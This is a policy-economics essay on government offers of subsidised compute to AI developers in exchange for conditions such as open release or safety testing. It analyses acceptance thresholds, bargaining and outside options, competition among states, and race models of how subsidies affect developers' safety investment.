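# Bargaining power and outside options in conditional public compute offers

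## What a conditional compute offer is and what each side wants from it

In a conditional compute offer, a government gives AI developers computing power, free or below the market price, and the developers accept stated requirements in return. Governments in Europe, Asia and North America run such programmes, mostly to build up a national AI industry or to help universities keep pace with large companies. Some AI governance researchers want states to use these offers for safety, giving companies compute in exchange for testing their models or disclosing more about them. How much testing or disclosure a government can require this way depends on what a developer could do if it refused.

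The European Union made such an offer in February 2026, and the Italian supercomputing centre CINECA set out the terms in *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). For one year, one winning bidder would receive up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the network of supercomputers that the EU and participating countries jointly fund. In return, it had to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), publish those numbers, known as weights, along with the model's design, and comply fully with the EU's AI Act. Only companies based in the EU and under EU control could lead a bid. In *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the European Commission said it expected the resulting models to be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

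A European company that met the entry requirements could take the machine time and publish its model, which competitors could then read. Or it could pay for its own compute, keep the weights private and sell access. A company with plenty of money and customers is probably better off paying its own way. A company that could never finance a run of that size gives up little by promising to publish, because without the grant it would have no model to keep private. A consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the competition in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

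### Compute, GPU-hours and training runs

*Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) defines compute as the services, hardware and infrastructure that computation needs. In AI, the word usually means the specialised chips, above all graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run models. Suppliers rent these out by the GPU-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. The Indian start-up Sarvam AI, for instance, received state support to use 4,096 of Nvidia's H100 chips for six months (Outlook Business, *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs*), which is about 18 million GPU-hours if the chips run continuously. A newer chip can do several times the work of an older one in the same hour, so offers measured in GPU-hours are hard to compare unless they name the chip.

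*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into a development phase, when its makers design, train and refine it, and a deployment phase, when many copies of it run for users. Training uses the most compute in development, and the final training run produces the released model. Some years ago, Google trained its PaLM language model for more than 64 days on thousands of chips, which would have cost $9 million to $23 million in rented cloud compute, according to *Future of Compute Review* (Heim and Anderljung, 2022).

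Research compute includes the final run and everything before it, such as small trials of a new design, comparisons of training data, and failed runs. A state can report a grant's coverage share (the fraction of compute cost, at list prices, that the state pays) with either the final run or all research compute as the base. Suppose a developer's experiments take three times as much compute as its final run. A grant that pays for the whole final run then has a coverage share of 100% of the final run but 25% of all research compute.

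### What states give

The simplest form of support is time on machines that the state owns or controls. The EU offers this, as does the United Kingdom through Sovereign AI, a £500 million public fund for AI companies. In April 2026 the UK government promised selected start-ups up to 1 million free GPU-hours each on the country's largest AI supercomputers (*AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*).

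An hour on a public supercomputer may be worth less to a company than an hour on a commercial cloud. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts, found that AI companies usually want systems built for AI work and available on demand. Many public supercomputers were developed for scientific simulation, which needs a different design, and users must often bid for time on them. Heim and Anderljung also asked whether researchers would do better with money, which they could spend on staff, data or compute, than with compute itself. In favor of providing compute directly, they noted that a national buyer can negotiate lower prices and that university purchasing rules make it hard for researchers to buy compute themselves.

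A state can instead pay part of a developer's bill from a private supplier. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that Chinese cities issue vouchers that cut the cost of compute by 40–50%. Sarvam received this type of support. TICE News reported in *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam’s Open Source Leap in AI* that renting Sarvam's chips for six months cost ₹246.71 crore (a crore is ten million), of which the subsidy covered ₹98.68 crore, or 40%.

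Canada's subsidy rate depends on where the compute is. Under the *Program Guide* of ISED, the country's industry ministry, the government pays two-thirds of a small firm's eligible costs for Canadian cloud services and, until 31 March 2027, half of its costs for foreign ones. This encourages domestic hosting without requiring it. The firm pays the rest, so a Canadian supplier is cheaper for it as long as that supplier charges less than one and a half times the foreign price.

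Governments can take equity in return for either money or compute. Britain's Sovereign AI fund invests money in some companies and receives shares, as a private investor would. India treats compute as the investment. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar described its subsidy as compute for equity, and the Free Press Journal reported that the state may end up with 1–2% of the company. Sovereign AI also obtained a right of first refusal from some of the start-ups that received compute, which lets it take up a future investment before other investors can. A developer in such a deal gives up part of its ownership but may not have to change how it builds its models.

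Some offers include benefits that are not counted in the coverage share. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, British companies that receive compute can also apply for help with visa costs if they meet further criteria. The fund also runs a separate scheme through which government bodies buy from AI start-ups. A young company may value a first government customer as much as the compute.

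### What states require

Open release is the condition with the longest record. In an earlier EU competition, four start-ups shared 8 million GPU-hours on two supercomputers. The operators of one of these, LUMI, expected the start-ups after a year either to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their findings. Nagar and Eaves note that companies in general may use EuroHPC machines if they commit to publishing the results. A commitment to openness can also come later, as when Sarvam pledged to release its models after industry figures objected that a company on public money was keeping them closed.

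Conditions on location and ownership are common too. The EU required the lead company to be under EU control. The UK requires applicants to carry out substantial AI research and development in the country, though they may have offices abroad.

Disclosure conditions require a developer to tell the state or the public things it would otherwise keep private, such as how much compute a model took, what data went into it or what its tests found. Safety-testing conditions require it to look for dangerous abilities or failures, and may also require it to use outside evaluators or delay release until someone has reviewed the results.

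These last conditions matter most for AI safety and are the least developed in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists safety requirements among the conditions that governments attach or consider, but its interviewees named open publication and particular licences as the most common. The headline terms of the EU and UK offers add no safety test. The EU requires compliance with the AI Act, and the UK's Sovereign AI requires due diligence and compliance with applicable law, including copyright law. Companies operating in those markets must already do most of this. Developers' applications to today's programmes therefore show that they are willing to publish or to locate in a country, but not that they are willing to undergo testing.

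### The comparison that decides acceptance

A developer that accepts an offer gets compute on the state's terms and bears the compliance cost, meaning everything the conditions take from it in staff time, tests and audits, delay, lost secrets and lost sales. If it refuses, it falls back on its outside option, the best it can do without the state, which for most companies is the cheapest compute they can buy or rent privately. The developer gains by accepting when the support is worth more than the outside option and the compliance cost combined. The acceptance threshold is the smallest coverage share at which the developer is no worse off for accepting.

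List prices can mislead in this comparison. A state that pays half the list price offers nothing to a company whose cloud contract already gives it half off. Other companies have no private alternative because nobody will lend or invest the money. Their outside option is a smaller model or no model, so they may accept heavy conditions for support that looks modest. Nagar and Eaves observe that early-stage start-ups in the United States may be able to draw on ample private finance, so the same company could bargain harder in San Francisco than in Milan.

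Conditions also burden some companies more than others. A promise to publish its models takes nothing from a firm that already does so, but it could destroy the business of a firm that earns its money by selling access to a private model.

### The case for attaching conditions

A state compute fund has a limited amount to give out, so it already has to choose among applicants. In an August 2022 submission to a British government review on behalf of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in Oxford, Heim and Anderljung argued that the choice should depend on responsible practice as well as scientific merit, including whether a project foresees the risks of its model and acts to prevent them. They proposed tiers, with more review for projects that receive more compute. Models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and better models can do more good and more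 harm, so the amount of compute is a rough advance measure of how much care a project needs.

They also wanted the fund to be able to host the finished models. Outsiders would use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model without holding a copy of it, and the host could watch for misuse and block it. Their example was a drug discovery AI system that proposed several new toxins after its makers redirected it to search for poisons. Such hosting conflicts with the open release that the EU now requires, since nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after its weights are public. A state has to choose between hosting and open release before it writes its terms.

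Sastry and colleagues treat such offers as part of a wider idea they call allocation. If policymakers can tell which developers are likely to use AI well, they can give those developers compute to speed them up, so that protective technologies, such as better cyber defence, arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. Subsidies could also help if safe systems cost more to build than careless ones. Compute suits the purpose because an owner can measure it and withhold it, which is much harder with data or algorithms. They argue that even well-meaning recipients of subsidised compute, such as universities and nonprofits, need oversight, because badly supervised public funding has paid for unjustifiably risky science before.

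The AI Now Institute, an American research group, makes a blunter proposal in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*. It wants Congress to attach binding terms to all the tax breaks, loans, quick permits and publicly backed infrastructure that the largest companies already receive. Companies that breached the terms would automatically have to repay the support, and independent data would replace their own assurances. The terms cover data centres' energy, water, jobs and finances, but the institute does not ask for tests of the models inside. It also opposes using the conditions to justify new subsidies. Its lesson from the CHIPS and Science Act, the American programme of subsidies for chip factories, applies to compute offers too. Officials there stated a preference for recipients that would not buy back their own shares, and the institute judges that a preference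 was too weak to ensure the money went into investment.

### The sceptics' reply

A sceptic can reply that the developers of most concern do not need the state's compute, and some of the evidence comes from proponents of conditional offers. Heim and Anderljung wrote in 2022 that large AI companies were building their own clusters or forming partnerships with cloud providers, and that private laboratories had produced every system to set a new record for training compute since 2016. Sastry and colleagues concede that growing private investment may make it harder for governments to play an active part in speeding up AI progress.

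Public programmes are small by comparison. Nagar and Eaves calculated in 2025 that the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, the main American scheme for researchers, provided the equivalent of about 5,000 H100 chips for the whole country, little more than Sarvam alone had for its six months. By October 2026 the US government was itself receiving compute from companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and others put $2.4 billion of AI tools and compute credits into the consortium of its Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, 2026). The British fund expected to allocate compute worth tens of millions of pounds to start-ups over the year.

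Sastry and colleagues describe a compute reserve that would change the balance of bargaining power. A government or group of governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market price, then lease or resell them. Companies would have a reason to take part because the reserve would be their main or only route to advanced chips, which would remove their outside option. Sastry and colleagues warn of the enormous upfront cost and of the power the reserve would give whoever ran it, and they do not recommend it outright.

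The sceptics' objection applies to only part of the proponents' case. GovAI's tiers were for recipients of a public fund, chiefly academics, and a government may reasonably refuse to pay for careless work even if that doesn't influence Google. AI Now's conditions attach to permits and tax relief, which cloud companies can't sell. But an offer of compute alone looks like a weak way to get a frontier developer (a company whose models are among the most capable) to carry out safety tests.

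The same offer can be strong for a start-up. The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said that even modest access to GPUs can transform a small company's prospects. The British programme drew over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours in its first three months, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That averages roughly 335,000 hours per applicant, about a third of the maximum grant, and the total would occupy some 7,600 chips for a year. Because applying takes little effort and the British conditions are light, these figures show demand for free compute but are a poor guide to how many applicants would stay if audits were required. A million free GPU-hours may decide whether a company of twenty people can train its model at all, while a frontier developer would hardly notice them. Any estimate of how much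 a state must cover should therefore specify the size of developer, as should evidence on prices, compliance costs and take-up.

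## When accepting pays: the acceptance threshold and the bargain over it

The acceptance threshold has two formulas, one for each way of combining public and private compute. C is the cost of the compute at list price and s is the coverage share, so the state pays sC. d is the discount off list price that the developer can get privately. K is the monetary cost of complying with the state's conditions, and Kp is the cost to the developer of private suppliers' conditions, such as a commitment to buy for several years.

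Sometimes the developer has to choose between the two sources, for instance when a subsidy applies only at approved suppliers and the whole training run has to sit in one place. If it accepts, it pays the remaining (1 − s)C and bears K. If it refuses, it pays (1 − d)C and bears Kp. Accepting is at least as good when

s ≥ d + (K − Kp)/C

The state's discount must match the private discount and also cover the extra cost of the state's conditions over the private ones, as a fraction of the bill. Only extra burdens count, so a test that the law already requires of every developer adds nothing to K.

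Other offers come on top of private compute. A start-up might keep its cloud contract and use a block of free hours on a public supercomputer as well. Those hours have a list price of sC, but the developer would have paid only (1 − d)sC for them, so that is what it saves. It keeps its private contract either way, and Kp drops out. Accepting is at least as good when

s ≥ K/((1 − d)C)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d)C shows that the money saved, (1 − d)sC, must be at least K. The developer's total bill therefore affects what share of it a state must cover, but not how much the state must give. This assumes that the developer would otherwise have bought the same hours itself. If it had already decided that further experiments were not worth the price, free hours for them are worth less to it than (1 − d)sC.

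### Illustrative cases

The figures below are made up to show the arithmetic. The start-up has a compute bill of $30 million at list price and a private discount of 10%. The frontier developer has a bill of $10 billion and a discount of 20%, and it would add any public compute to its own.

| Developer | Conditions | Threshold | Compute needed, at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, public compute replaces private deal | K = $2m, Kp = $0.5m | 15% | $4.5m |
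| Start-up, public compute on top | K = $2m | 7.4% | $2.2m |
| Frontier developer | Paperwork, K = $5m | 0.06% | $6.25m |
| Frontier developer | Delayed release, K = $500m | 6.25% | $625m |
| Frontier developer | Release of weights, K = $12bn | 150% | $15bn |

A fixed cost matters most to the smallest firms. If the start-up's bill were $5 million instead of $30 million, with the same conditions, the replacement threshold would rise from 15% to 40%. Paperwork is trivial for the frontier developer because its cost is fixed and the developer is large, but the costs of delay and lost secrets grow with the value of the model.

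Even if the state covered all of the frontier developer's compute, that wouldn't be enough to persuade the developer to release its weights. The state could in principle pay $12 billion in cash instead. Cash may be cheaper for the state even for smaller sums. A state that buys compute at list price spends $625 million to give this developer something worth $500 million, because the developer can buy the same hours for a fifth less. Compute is the better way to pay only if the state can buy it more cheaply than the developer can.

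Actual public budgets are closer to the start-up's end of the table. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) reports that Beijing allocates 100 million RMB a year to compute subsidies for firms running large-scale model services, and that Shenzhen has a programme of 500 million RMB a year that pays up to half of a firm's compute costs. Shenzhen's budget, roughly $70 million, would bring about 15 of the illustrative start-ups to the 15% threshold. Paying one frontier developer for one delay would take about nine years of that budget, or most of Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI fund, which also has other things to fund.

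The paperwork case is easier than the sceptics' argument suggests. Many governments could afford a grant of $6.25 million, which would be enough if the conditions required only paperwork. But a frontier developer may also count its executives' attention and the risk that agreeing with one government will lead others to ask for the same thing. Both belong in K and could easily exceed the grant. The money itself is unlikely to tempt a company of this size.

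A state can also use the formulas in reverse to find the most costly conditions a developer would accept for a given offer. At Shenzhen's maximum of 50%, the illustrative start-up would accept a replacement offer with conditions costing it up to $12.5 million, more than six times the $2 million in the table. That offer would cost the state $15 million, enough to bring three other start-ups to their thresholds with the $2 million conditions. A government therefore has to choose between imposing heavy conditions on a few developers and lighter ones on many.

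Past decisions can put a ceiling on K. India paid 40% of Sarvam AI's ₹246.71 crore bill. If Sarvam could have found an unconditional private discount of 10%, its decision to accept India's offer showed that it expected the terms, including the shares it gave up, to cost it no more than ₹74 crore.

That inference fails if Sarvam could not have paid a private bill at all, and many start-ups are in that position. Suppose the illustrative start-up has $20 million in cash and no lender, and its model would earn it $40 million. After spending $2 million on compliance, it has $18 million left for the $30 million run, so the state must cover the other $12 million, or 40%. At that share the start-up makes $20 million ($40 million less $18 million and $2 million), and without the grant it makes nothing. It would therefore accept further conditions costing up to $20 million, as long as they reduce later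 income and don't take cash now. It might agree to publish the model, for example. But an audit bill of $2 million, due before the model earns anything, would raise the share that the state must cover to 47%.

### Dividing the gain

The threshold is the least a state must give, and the most it should give is B, the value to the public of the developer's compliance and the model that comes with it. B can include more than safety. In the economic model of *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, a compute subsidy lowers the developer's costs, the developer charges less for adapting its AI model to customers' needs, and consumers gain. The subsidy is worth its cost only when compute and data preparation are fairly cheap, so a large B is not guaranteed.

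If B is $10 million and K is $2 million, any support worth between $2 million and $10 million to the developer leaves both sides better off, and together they gain $8 million. This assumes that a dollar of support costs the state a dollar, that neither side minds risk, that both know B and K, that the developer keeps its promises, and that it doesn't use the public compute to free its own money for work without conditions.

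If the state can make a single final offer, it pays 2 or slightly more and keeps nearly the whole gain. If the two sides bargain as equals, the usual prediction is the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of their gains. Each side's gain is measured from the disagreement point, which is what the two would have without a deal. Here the state's gain is 10 minus the payment, and the developer's is the payment minus 2. The product is highest at a payment of 6, where each side gains 4 and the product is 4 × 4 = 16. It is 5 × 3 = 15 at a payment of 5 and 3 × 5 = 15 at a payment of 7.

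Ordinary haggling leads to nearly the same split as maximizing the product of the two sides' gains, so that rule is less arbitrary than it looks. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, set out a model in which two sides take turns making offers and each loses something by waiting. Whoever makes an offer has to give the other side just enough that it would rather accept than wait a round and make a counteroffer. If the gain loses a tenth of its value with each round of delay, the side that goes first gets about 53% of it, and if the gain loses a hundredth, that side gets 50.25%. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first disappears, and equally patient parties split the gain in half.

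The more impatient party gets a smaller share of the gain. If the developer's discount rate (the rate at which future money loses value for it) is twice the state's, the developer gets a third of the gain and the payment falls from 6 to about 4.7. A start-up about to run out of cash is impatient in this sense, and so is a ministry that loses any budget it hasn't spent by the end of the year.

Which result applies depends on whether the state can credibly refuse to negotiate. Binmore and colleagues, following the economist Thomas Schelling, doubt that bargainers can often commit themselves to a final offer, because the other side can ignore the threat unless carrying it out would be in the threatener's interest. A public programme is better placed than most bargainers to make that commitment. Once the EU had published the terms of its frontier model competition, it could hardly soften them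 for one bidder without being unfair to the others, and a bidder that found them too demanding could stay out. A government in private talks with a single frontier developer has no other bidders to treat fairly, so the developer can reasonably expect half the gain.

### What a rival offer is worth

Now suppose the developer has another offer, from a private supplier or another state, that would leave it 3 better off after accounting for the rival's conditions. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) argued in *An Outside Option Experiment* that such an offer raises the price only if the developer would otherwise leave, which is known as the outside-option principle.

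Without the rival offer, the developer expects to gain 4 from a payment of 6. If the rival offer is worth 3, the state can ignore a threat to leave, because the developer would lose by carrying it out, and the payment stays at 6. If the rival offer is worth 6, the threat is credible. The state must raise the payment to 8 to leave the developer with 6, but it need not pay more because the developer has no better option. If the rival offer is worth more than 8, the state would have to pay more than the 10 it stands to gain to match it, so the developer leaves.

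The older method treats the rival offer as the disagreement point, so the two sides split only what they gain beyond it. A rival offer worth 3 leaves 5 to split, and the developer gets 3 plus half of 5, or 5.5. Adding the 2 that covers K gives a payment of 7.5.

| Value of rival offer to developer | State makes a final offer | Outside-option principle | Rival offer as disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
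| None | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The final-offer column shows the acceptance threshold, which rises one for one with the value of the rival offer. In a negotiation, under the outside-option principle, a modest rival offer does not improve the developer's terms, because the developer was already getting more than its threshold.

The right method depends on why the two sides want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) showed that alternating offers lead to the Nash solution, but with a disagreement point that depends on this motive. If the two sides only dislike delay, the disagreement point is what each receives while the talks go on. In a wage dispute, that is the income workers and employer each have during the strike, and what the workers could earn in another job matters only as a threat to leave.

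If a developer already trains on a private cloud and keeps earning while it negotiates with the state, those earnings are part of its disagreement point, and higher earnings improve its terms. If it instead has a private contract it could sign, but signing would end the talks, that contract is an outside option. It affects the price only when it is worth more to the developer than what the state would have paid anyway.

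Talks can also collapse for outside reasons. An election or a budget cut might end the programme and leave the developer with only its rival offer. In Binmore and colleagues' formula, a fallback worth b enters the disagreement point as b × λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ is the discount rate. If λ is very small relative to ρ, a fallback of 3 counts for almost nothing and the payment is about 6. If λ equals ρ for both sides, the fallback counts for 1.5 and the payment is 6.75. If λ is much larger than ρ, it counts almost in full and the payment is about 7.5. A state whose programme is politically fragile therefore pays more to a developer with a rival offer.

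Laboratory evidence mostly favours the outside-option principle. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton found that it predicted their subjects' deals better than the older method did. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested a wider range of theories on 210 people, nearly all of them students, in Paris and Tokyo. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money, and could exchange messages and proposals freely. The researchers varied how much each hen earned, the tax on eggs and how many hens each player kept if they failed to agree, across 12 situations.

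A rule called deal-me-out was the best predictor on average, while the Nash solution did poorly. Deal-me-out splits the payoff equally unless one player would do better by refusing, in which case that player gets just enough to stay. It is the outside-option principle with an equal split as the starting point.

In Anbarci and Feltovich's *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (2013), equal division was the most common deal, even in some cases where one player would have earned more by refusing. Players gave up as much as 44% of their fallback for an equal split, though such deals were rare when the sacrifice would have been 62% or more. They also responded to changes in their own or their opponent's fallback only about half as much as theory predicts.

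The participants were students playing for about the price of a meal. A company with lawyers and shareholders would be much less likely to accept less than its fallback out of fairness, so the outside-option floor should be firmer for developers than it was in Paris or Tokyo. The weak response to fallbacks is harder to dismiss, because ministry negotiators may settle for something that looks like an even split. A developer's strong position may then improve its terms less than the arithmetic implies.

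### Several states, one developer

The rival offer may come from another government. Binmore and colleagues analyse a seller with one item and two possible buyers, and the same calculation applies to a developer that can sign with one of two states. Suppose a deal with state A would create a total gain of 8, as before, and a deal with state B would create 6. Neither state can give the developer more than the total gain from its own deal.

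If the developer can put its demands to both states at once and hear both replies, B's interest raises A's payment from 6 to 8. B would let the developer gain up to 6, so A has to match that. If B's deal created a gain of only 3, A could ignore it. If B's deal created a gain of 8, as A's does, the two states would bid until the developer had the whole gain, and the winner would pay 10 for a benefit of 10.

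The result changes if the developer can negotiate with only one state at a time and must end talks with A to start them with B. The option of switching to B then doesn't improve the developer's deal with A, even with a gain of 6, because B would also bargain and end up giving only half of its gain, or 3, which is less than the 4 that A already gives. So a state has good reason to keep its talks separate from its rivals' and to avoid written offers that a developer can show to others, while a developer wants offers it can compare side by side.

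American states bidding for factories are much closer to the open auction. Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, studied about 400 subsidy deals between 2002 and 2017. The average firm promised 1,400 jobs and received $150 million over ten years. A firm typically draws up a shortlist of sites, asks each state for an offer and tells each about the others' bids. In Slattery's model, the winning state pays just enough to match what the firm would have gained from choosing the runner-up. A state with an extra percentage point of corporate tax has to pay about $11 million more to win an average-sized manufacturing plant. A safety condition would work like that tax, since a state that asks more of the firm than its rival does would have to compensate the firm for the difference.

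Slattery estimates that the states gave firms $40 billion for $13 billion in gains. Competition raised total welfare by only about 4% compared with a ban on such subsidies, by letting places that badly wanted a factory outbid places that cared less. Firms captured all of that increase, and the states as a group would do better under a ban. According to Microeconomic Insights' summary of *Bidding for Firms*, a ban would be hard to sustain because many states in the Midwest and South would lose most of the firms they had attracted with subsidies, while New York, California, Texas and Virginia would keep theirs or gain more.

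The European Union restricts this kind of bidding among its members, but it has made an exception for rivals outside the bloc. In January 2024 the European Commission approved €902 million of German aid for a battery factory that Northvolt, a Swedish company, might otherwise have built in the United States. Jones (2024) reported that this was the first use of "matching aid" and that the investment was worth €2.5 billion, so the aid covered about 36% of it. Vestager, in *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager*, explained that the rules allowed larger sums where foreign subsidies might draw an investment away. According to Power Technology, the Commission called the aid the minimum necessary and said it did not make Germany more profitable for the company than the United States. This policy follows the outside-option principle, since the state pays only enough to match the rival offer.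 The size of the German aid therefore depended partly on the American subsidy.

A state facing a rival offer can provide more compute instead of weakening its conditions. But public compute programmes tend to have a fixed stock of machine time, and a state that can't provide more has to ease its conditions to compete. Suppose its compute is worth 6 to the developer and its conditions impose a burden of 2, so the developer gains 4. If a rival offer is worth 5, the state has to cut the burden to 1. If the rival offer is worth 6, the state has to drop all its conditions.

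A state under pressure is likely to drop safety conditions early, because a test that catches a dangerous model protects people everywhere, while a domestic office benefits the country that requires it. Suppose the conditions that cost 2 are a test, which costs the developer 1.5, and an office, which costs it 0.5. The office is worth 2 to the host state, and the test is worth 5 to the world but only 1 to that state. The state will drop the test and keep the office, and the world loses 3.5 on balance. Even a state with money to spare would have little reason of its own to pay for the test. This may partly explain why the British and EU programmes have rules about where a company is based but no added safety tests.

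States could agree on a common minimum set of conditions. If every competing government required the same test, its cost would cancel out when the developer compared their offers. The cost would still count when the developer compared them with private compute, so the agreement would prevent undercutting by other governments but not by cloud companies. The EU already has something like this, since its members pool machine time in EuroHPC and set common terms for it.

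A state may want a developer too much to bargain hard. Stanciuc's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Austria urged the EU to look into hosting Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, after Washington cut foreign access to the company's top models. Austria's aim, according to The Express Tribune's *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026), was to keep Europe connected to major AI innovations. Access to the models is part of B. If B is 20 instead of 10, an equal split raises the payment from 6 to 11 for the same conditions.

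The state can also have the advantage. When many start-ups want a few grants, it can make them compete. Suppose there is one grant and two applicants, whose deals would create gains of 8 and 6. If they bid against each other by offering to do more or take less, the state can secure at least 6 of the 8, leaving the winner at most 2. The British programme may be able to ask for more than it does, because demand for its free hours is high. But it sets the same light terms for everyone, and applicants don't compete on how much testing they will accept.

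### When the state doesn't know what its conditions cost

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know K. In reality the developer knows much more than the state about what an audit or a delay would cost it, and it has a reason to exaggerate that cost.

Suppose K is equally likely to be 2 or 7, and B is still 10. The state makes one final offer. If it offers 7, every developer accepts and the state gains 3. If it offers 2, only the low-cost developer accepts, and the state gains 8 half of the time, or 4 on average. The state does better with the low offer, even though it loses a deal with the high-cost developer that would have created a gain of 3. It would offer 7 only if it thought the chance of a low cost was below 3 in 8, and the low-cost developer would then collect 5 more than its conditions cost.

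Better negotiation can't remove the problem entirely. Binmore and colleagues report a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite that covers bargaining in which each side knows only its own value and the two ranges of possible values overlap. No procedure can bring about every worthwhile deal if both sides must join willingly and neither can gain by misrepresenting its value. If B and K could each be anything from 0 to 10 with equal likelihood, the best procedure produces a deal only when B exceeds K by at least 2.5, so worthwhile deals with smaller gains are lost. Bargainers may also use delay to prove their position, since a developer that really would lose 7 can hold out more easily than one that is pretending. Delay matters when models go out of date quickly.

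A state can reduce the loss by offering a choice. Suppose it also offers a smaller grant, worth 0.5, to developers that only disclose information about their model, and that this disclosure costs any developer 0.5 and is worth 2 to the state. Developers with low audit costs take the grant of 2 and accept the audit, if the state raises that grant slightly to make them prefer it. Those with high costs take the smaller grant. The state's average gain rises from 4 to about 4.75, and it learns which developers find audits expensive without relying on their claims.

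## Models of AI races: whether subsidised compute makes developers safer

The bargaining analysis took the public value of a developer's compliance as given. Several economists have modelled one part of that value, which is how cheaper compute changes the care that competing developers take. Most of their models describe a race to be first. The race affects both what a state gets for its compute and how much it must offer.

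### Compute divided between performance and safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who buy compute at a set price and divide it between two uses. Performance work makes a developer's system better than its rivals' systems, and safety work makes a disaster less likely. If X_P and X_S are the amounts of compute for each, then

P = b × X_P^β

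S = a × X_S^α / P^θ

P is performance and S is safety. The constants a and b reflect how good the developer is at performance and safety work, and α and β reflect how quickly extra compute improves each. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it improves.

S is a developer's odds of avoiding a disaster, so a developer with S = 4 avoids one 80% of the time. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster. If two developers both have S = 4, the chance that neither causes one is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

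A developer's chance of finishing first, q, is its share of total performance. If its system is twice as good as its only rival's, it wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. If there is one, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses D. With σ as the chance of no disaster, each developer tries to maximise

σq − (1 − σ)D − the cost of its compute

Racing developers put too little compute into safety because a developer that moves compute from safety to performance keeps the whole improvement in q, while its rivals bear part of the extra risk.

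Suppose a state makes compute cheaper for everyone. In Jensen and colleagues' example, α and β are both 0.5, so performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute used for them. If both developers respond by buying four times as much compute for each, performance doubles. The extra safety compute alone would double S, but the higher performance divides S by 2^θ. With θ = 2, S falls from 4 to 2, and the chance that neither developer causes a disaster falls from 64% to 44%. With θ = 0.5, S rises from 4 to about 5.7, and the chance rises from 64% to 72%.

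The two effects cancel at θ = 1 in this example, and at θ = α/β in general. Multiplying all compute by c > 1 multiplies S by c^(α − θβ), so S falls when θ > α/β. As the danger grows, developers in the model also shift some of their compute to safety, which makes the fall in S smaller but doesn't reverse it.

A subsidy for one developer works differently. If its compute becomes cheap enough, its rivals can barely compete, so it no longer needs to put everything into performance and can afford a great deal of safety work. The chance of a safe outcome approaches 100% as the price it pays for compute approaches zero. A smaller subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely unless θ is low, because the developer still has to outcompete its rivals. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, adds that a small lead can be especially dangerous, since developers that are behind may cut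 safety to catch up.

The large subsidy is hardly practical. The state would have to pay nearly all the compute costs of a developer that buys more compute as the price falls, and it would be choosing the industry's winner. The result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If developers gain from having advanced AI sooner even without rivals, they still have a reason to hurry once the competition is gone.

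Jensen and colleagues also tested a 50% discount, the most that Shenzhen's programme pays, with one developer twice as productive as the other at performance work. It was safest to subsidise only the stronger developer when θ was moderately high, and neither developer when θ was higher still. Subsidising the more careful developer is not reliably better either. If one developer fears a disaster more than the other, subsidising it may push its rival to cut corners. Subsidising the less careful one eases the pressure on that developer, and the careful one won't give up as much safety to keep pace. Helping the careful developer was clearly better only when its rival thought safety took almost no effort, and only if the winner was the only one who could cause a disaster.

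These results come from a computer search in which each developer responded to the others until none wanted to change plans. The researchers checked each claim at many parameter values but did not prove it for all of them.

These subsidies carry no conditions, so the compliance cost is zero. If a developer can add the subsidised compute to what it already buys, its acceptance threshold is also zero. A developer has no reason to refuse even when the subsidy makes the whole industry less safe, because refusing would leave it with more expensive compute while its rivals bought more of it. A programme with no safety conditions can therefore be very popular and still increase the risk.

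### Paying for safety

Jensen concludes in a summary that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit is probably much better. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* describes a later comparison by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu of three measures: a subsidy that developers can spend only on safety research, a subsidy on all their spending if an auditor certifies that their plans meet a safety threshold, and a penalty, with no subsidy, for developers who fall short. All three did better than compute that developers could use as they liked. Certification and penalties could be significantly more effective than the safety-only subsidy, both in cost and in the safety achieved, but Jensen gives no figures for this ranking.

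Judging by the first model, the safety-only subsidy is weaker because cheaper safety work also makes it less dangerous to build a more powerful system, so a developer can use some of the benefit to go faster. Certification prevents this by fixing the safety level the developer must reach with the subsidy. A state that only picks a developer with a good record doesn't get this protection, because the developer may become less careful once it has the subsidy.

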